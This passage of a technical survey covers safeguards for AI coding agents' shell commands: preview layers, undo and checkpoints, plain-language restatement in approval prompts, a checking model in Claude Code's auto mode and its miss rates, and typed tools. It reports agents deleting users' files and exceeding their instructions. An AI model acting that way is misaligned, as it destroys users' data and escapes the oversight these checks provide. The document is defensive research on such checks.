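Two commands on a folder with the files `a.txt` and `b.txt` would go like this:

```
                  upper layer                      command sees    real folder
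start             empty                            a.txt b.txt     a.txt b.txt
rm a.txt          a.txt deleted                    b.txt           a.txt b.txt
mv b.txt c.txt    a.txt, b.txt deleted; new c.txt  c.txt           a.txt b.txt
```

The second command works on the result of the first, as it would in a real run. `try` can also keep a layer and put another on top, so a later command can read changes the user has not yet accepted.

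Lamprou and colleagues give the example of a script, `delete.sh`, that a language model writes when a user asks it to clean up the folder containing the script:

```
rm -fr "$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"/*
```

The script has the same bug as the Steam updater, and running it with `sh delete.sh` triggers the bug. If the user runs `try sh delete.sh` instead, the deletions happen only in the upper layer. The list of changes then includes `/home` and `/etc`, and the user can discard them all.

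Their other example is `find . -name '*tmp*' -delete`, which is meant to delete everything with `tmp` in its name. `find` has no dry-run option, so people usually preview the command by leaving out `-delete`, which prints the matching names. That list can differ from what the real run deletes. Suppose the matches are `tmp.log` and a folder `tmp_build` that contains `main.o`. The preview prints both names, but `-delete` removes only empty folders and would fail on `tmp_build`. `try -n`, which shows the changes and discards them, would list only `tmp.log`. Previewing with `find` also means adding `-delete` back for the real run. Because `find` processes its conditions from left to right, putting it in the wrong place, as in `find . -delete -name '*tmp*'`, deletes everything in the folder.

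A harness has to put `try` around the whole shell, because in `try make clean && rm -rf dist` the second command runs for real, just as it would if `echo` were used in place of `try`. When `try` wraps the shell, it records the effects of the command the shell received, including any changes made to that command on its way from the model.

### Accuracy and speed

Lamprou and colleagues tested `try` on 25 programs and scripts. In every case it captured the relevant changes, and the output and resulting files matched those of a run without `try`. They checked this by hand and by comparing checksums (short codes computed from file contents) for the whole file system.

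Five of the 25 were scripts that ChatGPT had written for ordinary tasks, such as compressing 10,000 files or sorting a file with ten million lines. They took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long with `try`. The compression script has a quoting flaw. It runs `sh -c 'gzip "{}"'` for each file, and `find` replaces the braces with the file's name, so a new shell would expand a dollar sign in that name. The benchmark measured speed and accuracy and did not test whether anyone would notice such a flaw.

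The paper's summary reports a slowdown of 1.0 to 8.3 times across all the tests, but its results also include 69.8 times for `git clean` and 82.6 times for `patch`. These two ratios are large because they compare `try` with each program's own dry-run mode, which does hardly any work. Across the five programs compared this way, the built-in dry runs took 0.03 seconds on average and `try` took 0.26 seconds. An agent usually waits longer than a quarter of a second for the model's next command.

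The overhead of `try` grows with the number of files a command changes. A program that does nothing takes 165 milliseconds under `try`, nearly all of it spent setting up and removing the private view. A program that creates 10,000 small files takes 11 seconds, including 6.3 seconds to close the view.

### Applying the recorded changes

With most previews, the user approves what they see and then runs the command again without the preview option. The second run can do something else, because the shell expands the command again and the files may have changed:

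```
preview          rm *.log matches a.log and b.log
meanwhile        another program creates c.log
second run       deletes a.log, b.log and c.log
try, applied     deletes a.log and b.log
```

An installation script from the internet may also change between two downloads. `try` avoids both problems by applying the changes it has already recorded instead of running the command again.

Applying a recording also has a smaller timing problem. `try` replaces each changed file whole, so it can overwrite an edit the user made after the command changed its private copy of that file. When it applies a folder deletion, it deletes whatever the folder contains by then. The wait between the preview and the decision should therefore be short, especially if several agents share a project.

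Users can also apply only some of the changes. This is useful when a command did its job but left extra files in the home directory. It can fail if the changes depend on each other, such as when the user accepts a new file but rejects the new folder that contains it. `try` then prints a warning.

### Effects that a file preview misses

`try` holds back changes to files, but by default a command inside it can still use the network. `try git push` sends the commits to the server immediately, and `try ssh host "rm -rf /srv/shop"` deletes the files on the other machine before `try` lists any changes. An option blocks the network, but the command then fails instead of showing what it would have done.

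A command can also behave differently in the private view than on the real system. It cannot send signals to processes outside the view, so an attempt to stop a running server has no effect. It also appears to run as the administrator and can ignore write protection, so it may succeed in the preview when it would normally stop with a permission error.

`try` runs only on Linux, so it would not have helped with the Windows accidents in Cursor.

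Someone also has to spot the wrong change in the list. Lamprou and colleagues report that users often discarded changes when a command had written outside the expected folder or when the list was longer than expected. In one case, `chmod +x *` made every file in a folder executable. But an installation can legitimately change thousands of files, and a single wrong deletion is easy to miss among them. An add-on sends the list to a language model for a summary, which is easier to read but can leave out the important line.

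Some errors don't appear in a list of paths. If a shell turns `$50` into `0` in a commit message, git adds the same kinds of files to its database as it would for the correct message. `try` is therefore much better at exposing the deletion of the wrong folder than a small error in a file's text.

### Keeping the old versions instead

When a command's changes are held in a private layer, other programs can't use them until someone decides to keep them. Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025), in *NaSh*, propose the reverse for a shell that takes requests in plain language. NaSh would apply each command's changes to the real files immediately and store the old versions in a separate layer, called an inverse overlay. The paper presents a design and includes no test of a working system.

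| | `try` | NaSh |
|---|---|---|
| New versions | in the private layer | in the real file system |
| Old versions | in the real file system | in the stored layer |
| Other programs see the changes | after the user applies them | immediately |
| Undoing a command | discard the layer | copy the old versions back |

NaSh gives users more time to notice a mistake. A user might ask for all log files in `/logs` to be deleted and find out days later that the command also removed a hidden file called `.system.log`. The user could then restore that file and keep the rest of the changes, as long as the old version was still in storage. Old versions take up disk space, so the shell might discard the oldest when space runs short.

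An undo is more likely to conflict with other work the later it happens. If a second command has since changed the same file, restoring the old version removes both changes. Gyawali and colleagues suggest giving each file a version number so that the shell can detect this and ask the user. Other conflicts are harder to find. If one command installs a package and another installs a second package that needs it, undoing only the first command breaks the second package, even though the two commands may have changed different files.

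For effects outside the file system, NaSh would block access to the network and to other processes unless the user allows it. Gyawali and colleagues also suggest that online services could offer an undo operation for each request, with a time limit where necessary. A cloud service might be able to delete a machine it had just created, but not refund the payment. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory and stored state in agents, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and reversal of external effects in fewer still.

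### Undo functions in current agents

Many coding agents have an undo function, but some of these functions don't cover shell commands, which caused nearly all the deletions in the accident reports. Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user prompt and can return files to it. According to Anthropic, it tracks only changes made with the file-editing tools, so it can't restore a file that a Bash command has changed. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* gives `sed -i` as an example of an untracked change. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* warns that checkpoints in its editor VS Code don't reverse completed terminal commands, network requests or deployments.

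Other agents use Git to take a snapshot of the whole project, which also covers changes made by shell commands. In June 2026, GitHub described a rewind function in Copilot CLI that returns the workspace to its state before a chosen prompt. Rewinding also reverts any edits the user has made since that prompt and deletes new files, and the user cannot undo it. Gemini CLI saves the project before a file-editing tool runs, but Google's *Checkpointing* says this feature is off by default. Cline takes a snapshot after every tool use, including shell commands. Cline's *Checkpoints* says that the cost of a mistake therefore "drops to nearly zero".

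That can be true only for mistakes inside the project. A project snapshot doesn't contain the user's other documents, and Kiro, another coding tool, lists files outside the working directory as untracked by its checkpoints. Gemini CLI keeps its snapshots in a folder inside the home directory, so a command that deletes the home directory also deletes the snapshots.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much this leaves out. It collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 207 of which describe actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Of these, 42% involved files outside the project, including leaked secrets. Where the reports said whether the user could recover, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent. These percentages describe the reported cases and not ordinary use.

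Undo functions can also fail. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Bug*, Cursor's staff wrote that they were tracking a bug in which undo deletes files instead of reverting them, and recommended frequent Git commits. OpenAI removed Codex's experimental `/undo` command after it had caused more problems than it solved, according to Vaughan (2026) in *Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI*. In */undo and Conversation Pollution in Codex*, a user asked OpenAI to bring the command back, and another replied with a homemade add-on that restores files through Git. Git doesn't cover files outside the repository or files the user has told it to ignore, and an agent can delete the folder that holds Git's history.

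### Tests of reversible execution for agents

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS to cover the whole disk. It is a Linux file system that sits between the agent and the real files. Like `try`, it holds changes back until the user accepts them. It also takes a snapshot after each command, shows the agent what changed and lets it return to an earlier state, but the agent cannot make its own changes permanent. A snapshot can't undo reading a password file or a private key, so YoloFS can ask the user before the agent reads one.

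OverlayFS is poorly suited to frequent snapshots, because each one adds another layer that the kernel has to search. In a test by Zhong and colleagues, it failed at about 50. YoloFS instead keeps one map from each path to the place where its contents are stored:

```
start                      report.txt → original file
mv report.txt old.txt      report.txt → nothing;  old.txt → original file
echo new > report.txt      report.txt → new file 1;  old.txt → original file
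```

Renaming a large file changes only the map and copies nothing. YoloFS records each change to the map in a log and marks the end of each command. To go back, it rebuilds the map from the log up to the chosen mark.

Snapshots don't have to slow an agent down much. When Zhong and colleagues tested a developer's workflow of building and changing the Linux kernel, YoloFS was as fast as an ordinary file system, except that it took 3.5 extra seconds at the end to make more than 100,000 files permanent. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that saves the agent's whole sandbox after each tool call. This added 1% to the running time of nine Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 20% for conventional full snapshots. BranchFS, from *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026), creates a private branch of the files in under 350 microseconds, but in the kernel test a bug stopped it after the first build.

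Restoring only the files can confuse an agent, because its conversation still describes the changes as made. *AgentRewind* (2026) therefore restores both the agent's context and its environment, and keeps a record of the earlier attempt so the agent can use what it learned.

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether an agent can recognize a harmful change. They wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command has a destructive side effect, such as a code formatter that deletes documentation. The agent was Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and they did not tell it to look for damage. Without YoloFS, the damage reached the real files in 10 of the 11 tasks, and in the other the agent asked the user first. With YoloFS, no damage reached the real files before review. The agent noticed the problem and undid the changes on its own in 8 tasks. In one, it saw that a code style checker had deleted two files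 and judged this unusual.

In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them because they seemed to fit the task. One script copied a project to a deployment folder and then deleted the original source code, which the agent took for normal deployment behavior. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the lists of changes were short. A wrong change would be harder to find in a larger project. YoloFS still held the three sets of changes so that the user could reject them, but the study did not test whether users would.

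## Restating a command in plain language before approval

Static analysis and dry runs can show that a command will delete a folder, but often only the user knows whether it should be deleted. Paraphrase-back restates the command in plain language so that the user, or a second model, can compare it with the request before it runs. Claude Code's approval prompts already include a simple version of this. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the description "Run the test suite" appears above the command `npm test`. Most approval prompts in current products, however, show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

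A restatement can also reveal a mistake that has nothing to do with shell syntax. Among the 290 reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected, the model pursued the wrong goal in 76 and went beyond the task in 50. It used a tool incorrectly, for example by quoting a path badly, in 27. A report could fall into more than one group.

### Four sources for a restatement

How much a restatement reveals depends on its source. Suppose an agent writes a script, `tests.sh`, that runs a program's tests with `HOME` set to a temporary folder:

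```
export HOME=/tmp/test
mkdir -p "$HOME"
./run-tests
```

The agent then runs `bash tests.sh; rm -rf "$HOME"`, intending to remove the temporary folder. But `bash tests.sh` starts a second shell, and the new value of `HOME` disappears when that shell ends. The first shell still has the old value, so `rm` receives `/home/ana`. The Codex deletions of July 2026 involved a similar mistake.

| Source | Restatement |
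|---|---|
| The model's plan | Run the tests with a temporary home folder, then delete that folder. |
| The command text | Run `tests.sh`, then delete the folder stored in `HOME` and everything in it. |
| The arguments after expansion | Run `tests.sh`, then delete `/home/ana` and everything in it. |
| The observed effects | 61,204 files deleted from `/home/ana`, including everything in `Documents`. |

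The first restatement correctly describes the model's intention but is wrong about the command. The second is accurate, but a user who has read the script will probably think it refers to `/tmp/test`. Only the last two name the folder that the user will lose.

To use the expanded arguments, a harness has to look up each value in the right shell at the right moment. If the agent had written `source tests.sh` instead of `bash tests.sh`, the script would have changed `HOME` in the first shell, and `rm` would have deleted only the temporary folder. A harness that expanded the whole line in advance would then warn about a loss that would not happen. It could also miss a real loss if a script changed a variable from a harmless path to an important one. Using the observed effects avoids this problem, but the harness can get them before approval only by doing a dry run.

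A restatement can also clarify an ambiguous request. Gyawali and colleagues give the example of a request to delete all log files in `/logs`, which doesn't specify what counts as a log file or whether to include subfolders. A prompt that reads "Delete the 14 files ending in `.log` directly inside `/logs`" specifies both while the user can still object.

### When a model explains its own command

The main objection to paraphrase-back is that a model may repeat its mistake when it explains its command. The agent in the example wrote `rm -rf "$HOME"` because it took `HOME` to be the temporary folder. If the harness asks the same model what the command does, the model still has the conversation that led to the mistake, so it may well answer that the command deletes the temporary folder. The user then sees a reassuring explanation of a dangerous command. The model might notice the mistake while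 explaining the command, but that isn't guaranteed.

One response is to have a second model check the command without seeing the first model's account of it. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model approves or blocks actions in the user's place, works this way. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's messages, its descriptions of the calls and the tools' results, partly so the agent can't talk the checker into a bad decision. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the tools' results, the checker did worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions.

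The checker missed 17% of the 52 cases in that set and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. The checker makes a decision rather than writing a restatement, as CARE's model judge does, but a harness could also withhold the agent's account from a model that restates commands.

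A second model can still lack the information it needs. It could work out the `HOME` example from the script and the shell's rules, but not the value of a variable that came from another program's output. Anthropic now gives its checker some of the information it would otherwise lack, by including the repository's current status before a command such as `git reset --hard`, which can discard uncommitted work, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

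A parser could also generate the restatement, using only the command's text and not what the command is supposed to do. From `rm -r build output`, a parser-based explainer would produce "Delete two items: `build` and `output`", even if the model had meant one folder. Yang and colleagues found a parser more reliable than a model on a related task, deciding whether a command had changed in delivery. The model, qwen3-coder-plus, wrongly reported a change in 15 of 35 unchanged pairs of sent and received texts, while their parser-based method made no such mistake. But a shell parser only identifies the words of a command. Someone also has to describe what each program does with its options, and the explainer has to use the parser of the shell that will run the command.

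The simplest reply is to show the full path of every file or folder the command will change. In the `HOME` example, the prompt could put the model's description, "Delete the temporary home folder", next to the path `/home/ana`. The user would only have to notice that the two don't match. Paths are less useful when the mistake is inside a file or a commit message.

### Restating code and rebuilding it

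*What It Wants Me To Say* (2023) reports a test of a method called grounded abstraction matching, which spreadsheet users tried through an Excel add-in. The user types a request, an early OpenAI code model writes a Python program for it, and the add-in runs the program and shows the result. The add-in hides the Python from the user. It parses the program with fixed rules and restates it as a list of steps that the user can edit.

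In the paper's example, a journalist has a table of astronauts and asks for their average mission length. Some cells in the new column are empty, so she reads the steps. One divides each astronaut's hours in space by the number of times "STS" appears in the list of missions. "STS" is part of the name of Space Shuttle missions, so the count is zero for astronauts who flew only on other spacecraft. She changes the step to count the commas in the list and add one, then runs it again.

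*Co-audit* (2023) presents the method as a way for users to check how a system has understood them and fix mistakes. But the journalist looked for a mistake because she had already seen a bad result, and a wrong `rm` command deletes the files before the user sees any result.

The steps also had to work as instructions. To test this, the researchers had the same model write a second program from the steps, then compared the two programs' outputs. The outputs matched about 85% of the time, both for 126 prepared requests and for 191 that people typed during the study.

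Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, turned this kind of round trip into a test of models. A model describes a piece of code, writes new code from the description, and passes if the two versions do the same thing. The scores correlated strongly with scores on existing tests of code writing. A harness could use a round trip to check the restatement of a single command:

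```
command        rm -r build output
restatement    Delete the folder "build output".
rebuilt        rm -r "build output"
```

The two commands have different argument lists, so the restatement must be wrong. But in the `HOME` example, a model could describe `rm -rf "$HOME"` as deleting the temporary home folder and then turn that description back into `rm -rf "$HOME"`. The regenerated command would match the original because the model made the same mistake in both directions. It would also match if the model accurately described the wrong command, because this check doesn't compare the command with the user's request.

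CodeSift, a 2024 method for scoring generated commands, does make that comparison. As Westenfelder and colleagues describe it, CodeSift uses a model first to describe a Bash command in plain language, then to compare the description with the original task. This is paraphrase-back with a model in the user's place. The CodeSift paper found the method more effective than conventional scoring methods. Westenfelder and colleagues object that describing a Bash command accurately is as hard as writing one, and that the paper didn't compare CodeSift with methods that run the command. Later work by CodeSift's developers concluded that running scripts in a controlled environment would be more reliable.

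### How accurately models explain commands

Models explain common commands fairly well and unusual ones less well. *RACONTEUR* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a command explainer for security analysts, built because general models gave wrong or invented explanations of complicated or unfamiliar commands. The explainer looks up a command's documentation and adds it to the model's input. This is especially useful for a company's in-house programs, because their manuals are not in a general model's training data.

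*Bash-Commenter* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test, in which human raters gave a perfect score for correctness to 28% of GPT-4.1's explanations and 27% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The team also trained a smaller model to explain Bash, and raters gave its explanations one of the top two correctness scores for 79.5% of single commands and 73.0% of longer scripts. The two general models date from 2025, and current ones probably do better.

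The kinds of mistakes in this test are a particular concern for approval prompts. A weaker version of the specialized model left out that `find` searches subfolders, for example. In the cases that the researchers analyzed, every method they tried also failed to recognize a common safeguard, the options `-print0` for `find` and `-0` for `xargs`. These options keep file names with spaces in one piece:

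```
find . -name '*.tmp' | xargs rm              "old notes.tmp" becomes two names
find . -name '*.tmp' -print0 | xargs -0 rm   "old notes.tmp" stays one name
```

A restatement such as "Delete all files ending in `.tmp`" fits both commands, so a user could not use it to tell the safe one from the dangerous one.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues trained their model on such details by changing one part of a command at a time, such as an option, and teaching the model to prefer the description of the original. A harness developer could similarly test restatements by removing a pair of quotes from a command. If the argument list changes but the restatement doesn't, the restatement is too vague to catch a quoting error.

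### Explanations in approval prompts

In a November 2026 experiment, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested what an approval prompt should contain (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*). Each of 80 volunteers approved or rejected 12 actions that an agent proposed, half of which broke a restriction that the user had set. In one task, the user allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copied detailed invoice data into a file called `report.csv`, then asked for permission to send it, a request that looked harmless by itself.

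The volunteers were divided into four groups of 20, and each group saw a different prompt.

| Content of the prompt | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
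| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice task, the last prompt explained that the attachment came from the detailed data and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence lowered unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the uncertainty range included no effect. It made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, where people with either of the last two prompts approved 7 of 30 actions.

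The study supports showing more than a short description, but its tasks involved email, documents and purchasing rather than shell commands. Hossain and colleagues also took the facts in their prompts from a record of the agent's actions, not from the agent's account of them. They did not test prompts that state the wrong consequence, and they warn that people might trust a confident but false summary. A harness that based its summary on a misreading of the command would create this risk.

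None of these studies asked people to approve shell commands with and without a plain-language restatement. In the closest test, Yang and colleagues told models how their commands had changed in delivery. After each changed call, the tool's result included the command the model had sent, the command the program had received, and the hop that had changed it. With this information, two Qwen2.5 models answered 7 and 12 of 135 multi-step questions on one PowerShell path, and 0 and 3 on another. These scores did not differ significantly from the models' scores without it. When the researchers repaired the first path instead, the models answered 12 and 17 more questions than before.

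The result is only weak evidence about whether a restatement could prevent an accident. The models got the information after the command had run, and they had to find a new command that would pass through the same path intact. A person or model that reviews a command before it runs has an easier task, since it only has to reject a bad one. Newer models might also make better use of the information than these two from 2024.

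### How people respond to approval prompts

A restatement helps only if the user reads it. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts; an earlier figure was 93%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone does not prove that people approve without reading. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People apparently examine a plan in plain language more closely than a single command, although plans are also longer, less frequent and more open to disagreement.

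Anthropic also ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, an approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures when it made auto mode the default on several plans, so it had an interest in auto mode comparing well. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. Even so, a quoting mistake is usually much harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command.

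*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust. People may approve out of habit or fatigue, or because they need to finish their work. Restating a command in the approval prompt also can't help when the harness doesn't show the prompt, and Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command.

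Reading carefully may not be enough either. In *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a user pointed out that a reviewer would have to expand the badly quoted command mentally exactly as `cmd.exe` does, "which nobody does mid-task". For the simplified June command from the accident reports, two restatements are possible:

```
from the model's text            Delete the folder C:\Users\ana\old.
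from what cmd.exe receives       Delete everything on the current drive,
                                 then delete C:\Users\ana\old.
```

The harness can produce the second restatement only if it follows the command through PowerShell and works out what `cmd.exe` will receive.

Sometimes the restatement is also much shorter than the command. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to replace the word `hello` in one file. Codex asked for approval to run a script that checked whether the file existed, edited it with `sed` and searched it for the new text. The prompt also offered to stop asking about `sed -i` commands. The script only changed one word in `/home/user/foo`. Zhong and colleagues found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of their 290 reports, while automatic approval contributed to 80.

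*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from an action. A short warning that a deletion will bypass the Recycle Bin might get more attention than another description of `rmdir`. Claude Code lets the user add a comment when rejecting a command, so someone who spots the wrong folder can name the right one before the agent tries again.

Finally, the action that runs has to be the one the user approved. Expanding `rm -rf "$DIR"` again after approval could produce a different path from the one the prompt showed. Hossain and colleagues recommend a new check whenever the arguments change after approval. A harness could avoid the second expansion by starting `rm` directly with the approved path.

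## Typed tools, argument lists and other ways to avoid shell parsing

If a harness starts `rm` itself and passes the approved path as an argument, no shell can split or expand that path. The harness can likewise pass most values an agent handles, including file names, commit messages and program text, through a channel that no shell parses.

### One deletion in three forms

Suppose an agent has to delete a folder called `invoices $US`, and the same project contains another folder called `invoices`. A model could plausibly write the shell command in three ways:

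```
as written     rm -r invoices $US
rm receives    rm | -r | invoices

as written     rm -r "invoices $US"
rm receives    rm | -r | invoices(space)

as written     rm -r 'invoices $US'
rm receives    rm | -r | invoices $US
```

The first command deletes the wrong folder, because the shell splits the name at the space and replaces the unset variable `US` with nothing. The second fails because it looks for a folder whose name ends in a space, and only the third is correct.

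With an argument list, the model supplies the separate strings and the harness starts `rm` with them. With a typed tool, the model fills in a named field:

```
argument list    ["rm", "-r", "--", "invoices $US"]
typed tool       delete_folder {"path": "invoices $US"}
```

The double quotes here belong to JSON, which gives the dollar sign no special meaning. The forms differ in the mistakes they leave possible:

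| Mistake | Shell string | Argument list | Delete tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A space splits the name | possible | ruled out | ruled out |
| A `$`, `~` or `*` expands | possible | ruled out | ruled out |
| A folder name such as `-r` acts as an option | possible | possible without `--` | ruled out |
| The path leads outside the project | possible | possible | the tool can refuse |
| The path names the wrong folder in the project | possible | possible | possible |

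The `~/` that erased a Mac's home directory in December 2025 would have meant a folder literally named `~` in an argument list. Argument lists help less on Windows, where the harness has to join the list into one string and escape it correctly. `rmdir` is also built into `cmd.exe`, so a harness can't run it without a shell. A delete tool can avoid both problems by calling the operating system's deletion function, and the last column of the table assumes it does. If the tool instead builds an `rm` command from the field and passes it to a shell, the first two mistakes are possible again.

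A delete tool can also check where a path leads. For a project in `/work/shop`, the check might work like this:

```
path field      resolved path               result
invoices $US    /work/shop/invoices $US     inside the project, delete
../photos       /work/photos                outside, refuse
.               /work/shop                  the whole project, refuse
invoices        /work/shop/invoices         inside the project, delete
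```

The tool has to resolve the path first, because `/work/shop/../photos` starts with the project's path but lies outside it. Even then, the tool would carry out the last request if the model had meant `invoices $US`. Both folders exist in the project, so nothing in the call reveals the mistake.

### Errors inside the fields

A model can still put the wrong value in a typed field. Li and colleagues ran a small pilot in which two models attempted 18 unpublished tasks from six QuoteBench families that suit typed operations. The models failed 11 of 36 attempts with structured operations, but only one with Bash commands run directly.

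Ten of the 11 failures left the wrong files or contents behind without stopping. The most common cause was that the model copied the marks around a text into the text itself. QuoteBench encloses the exact text for a task in double angle brackets, and the instructions explain that the brackets are not part of it. With an invented text, the mistake looks like this:

```
instruction    Write ⟨⟨50% off⟩⟩ to sale.txt
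right value    50% off
wrong value    ⟨⟨50% off⟩⟩
```

The prompt for the typed operations also asked the models to preserve every literal character, which may have encouraged them to copy the brackets. The brackets are specific to the benchmark, but users often put file names in quotation marks, and a model could copy those too. The pilot is weak evidence against typed tools in general. It was small and compared them only with a single Bash shell, where strong models rarely make quoting mistakes. Li and colleagues did not compare typed operations with a path that has an unannounced second parser, where most shell commands fail.

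The program behind a typed tool can also change a correct value. Yang and colleagues sent their 20 difficult strings to servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Six of these servers pass a command to a shell as a single string, and four of the six changed at least one of the test strings on Windows. Three servers that store a git commit message changed none.

Some servers altered values even without a shell. A web-fetching server changed a backslash in an address to a slash. When a table's name needed quoting, a SQLite server described a table that did not exist. On Windows, a file server asked to write to `a:b` put the text in a hidden part of the file `a`, because the Windows file system uses a colon to name such parts. Each server reported success, and none of the tool descriptions mentioned the change. A typed field keeps a value intact only until another parser reads it, such as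 one in a database or file system.

### Editing code by name

Typed tools can also let the model refer to things by name instead of reproducing text exactly. *CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested this for program code. Many coding agents edit a file by giving a passage to find and its replacement. The edit fails if the passage to find differs from the file by a single space or occurs twice. CODESTRUCT lets the model name a function instead, for example `shop.py::Cart::total`. Its edit tool parses the file into a syntax tree, finds the function, inserts the new code with the right indentation, and rejects the edit if the result is not valid code.

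The researchers tried six models on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests for Python projects.

| Model | Solved with text edits | Solved with CODESTRUCT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.4% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 19.6% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 61.2% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.8% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 13.0% |

Failed edits per task fell by 76% to 88% for GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-Coder, although these models solved only slightly more tasks. An agent usually gets an error message after a failed text edit and can try again, so most of those failures had only slowed the agent down. GPT-5-nano gained the most because it had finished 233 of the 500 tasks without producing any change when using text edits, compared with 36 when using CODESTRUCT.

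Converting only some tools to structured versions can work worse than converting all or none of them. Qwen3-32B solved only 8.2% of the tasks when it had the structured edit tool but not the matching tool for reading code.

The gains in these results come from naming functions and checking syntax. They don't show how typed tools compare with a shell, because replacing a passage through an edit tool already avoids shell parsing. The syntax check also doesn't detect edits that are valid but wrong.

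### Escaping and temporary scripts

A harness can keep the shell and still avoid most delivery errors. If it has to put a command inside another command, it can escape the text first. For Bash, it can use single quotes, with the `'\''` form for any single quote inside the text:

```
model writes        rm -r 'invoices $US'
harness builds      bash -c 'rm -r '\''invoices $US'\'''
inner shell runs    rm -r 'invoices $US'
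```

As noted earlier, this removed all the damage from QuoteBench's added parser. Saving the reply in a temporary script and running the script worked equally well. Li and colleagues tried scripts on the 448 replies from the main test and on 126 replies to an earlier set of private tasks. Every reply had the same outcome as when Bash ran it directly. The private tasks show the size of the effect:

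| Model | Run directly | Pasted into a wrapper | Temporary script |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 of 42 | 8 of 42 | 41 of 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 of 42 | 7 of 42 | 40 of 42 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 30 of 42 | 9 of 42 | 30 of 42 |

Neither method repairs a generation error, and a script leaves a file that someone has to delete.

The harness can escape a command only at a boundary it controls, so when the model writes `ssh host "..."`, the model has to get the quoting right. It can avoid most quoting problems by saving the commands in a file and running `ssh host 'bash -s' < cleanup.sh`. The shell on the server then reads the commands from standard input, and no other shell parses them.

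### INTACT and the limits of extra quotes

A script protects a command on its way to the shell, but not the arguments that the shell then passes to a program. On Windows, both steps can go wrong. Yang and colleagues built INTACT, a repair tool that chooses a delivery method based on which step causes the damage.

Adding quotes seems simpler, but another program parses the added quotes too. Take the earlier commit message on the path that Aider uses, where quotes can disappear first when `powershell.exe` starts and again when PowerShell 5.1 starts git:

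```
harness builds        powershell.exe -Command git commit -m 'Fix \"undo\" button'
PowerShell parses     git commit -m 'Fix "undo" button'
PowerShell passes on  git commit -m "Fix "undo" button"
git receives          git | commit | -m | Fix undo button
```

The backslashes protect the quotes at the first step, but the second step removes the quotes. Three backslashes before each quote would work here, but on a path with only the second fault they would leave stray backslashes in the message. In the test with faults planted at known hops, requoting every argument repaired only 3 of the 30 changed calls. INTACT repaired 17 and refused the other 13, in which the target program parsed its arguments incorrectly.

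INTACT handles the commit message in two steps. It first escapes the quotes for git, as PowerShell 5.1 should have done. It then converts the whole script to Base64, an encoding made of letters, digits and a few signs, and passes it with PowerShell's `-EncodedCommand` option:

```
script for PowerShell    git commit -m 'Fix \"undo\" button'
harness runs             powershell.exe -EncodedCommand ZwBpAHQAIABjAG8A...
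git receives             git | commit | -m | Fix "undo" button
```

The encoded text contains no spaces or quotes, so `powershell.exe` has nothing to split or remove. The script has to be finished before it is encoded.

The researchers tested INTACT on their paired risky and harmless tasks. They counted a pair as lost if the agent passed the harmless version but failed the risky one. They then replayed the recorded actions with the faulty hops repaired.

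| Path | Repair | Lost pairs recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code to Git Bash | the command goes into a file that Bash reads | 20 of 22 |
| PowerShell 5.1, with the script passed as one argument | arguments escaped for the target program | 48 of 70 |
| PowerShell 5.1, launched as in Aider | both steps shown above | 69 of 81 |
| All | | 137 of 173 |

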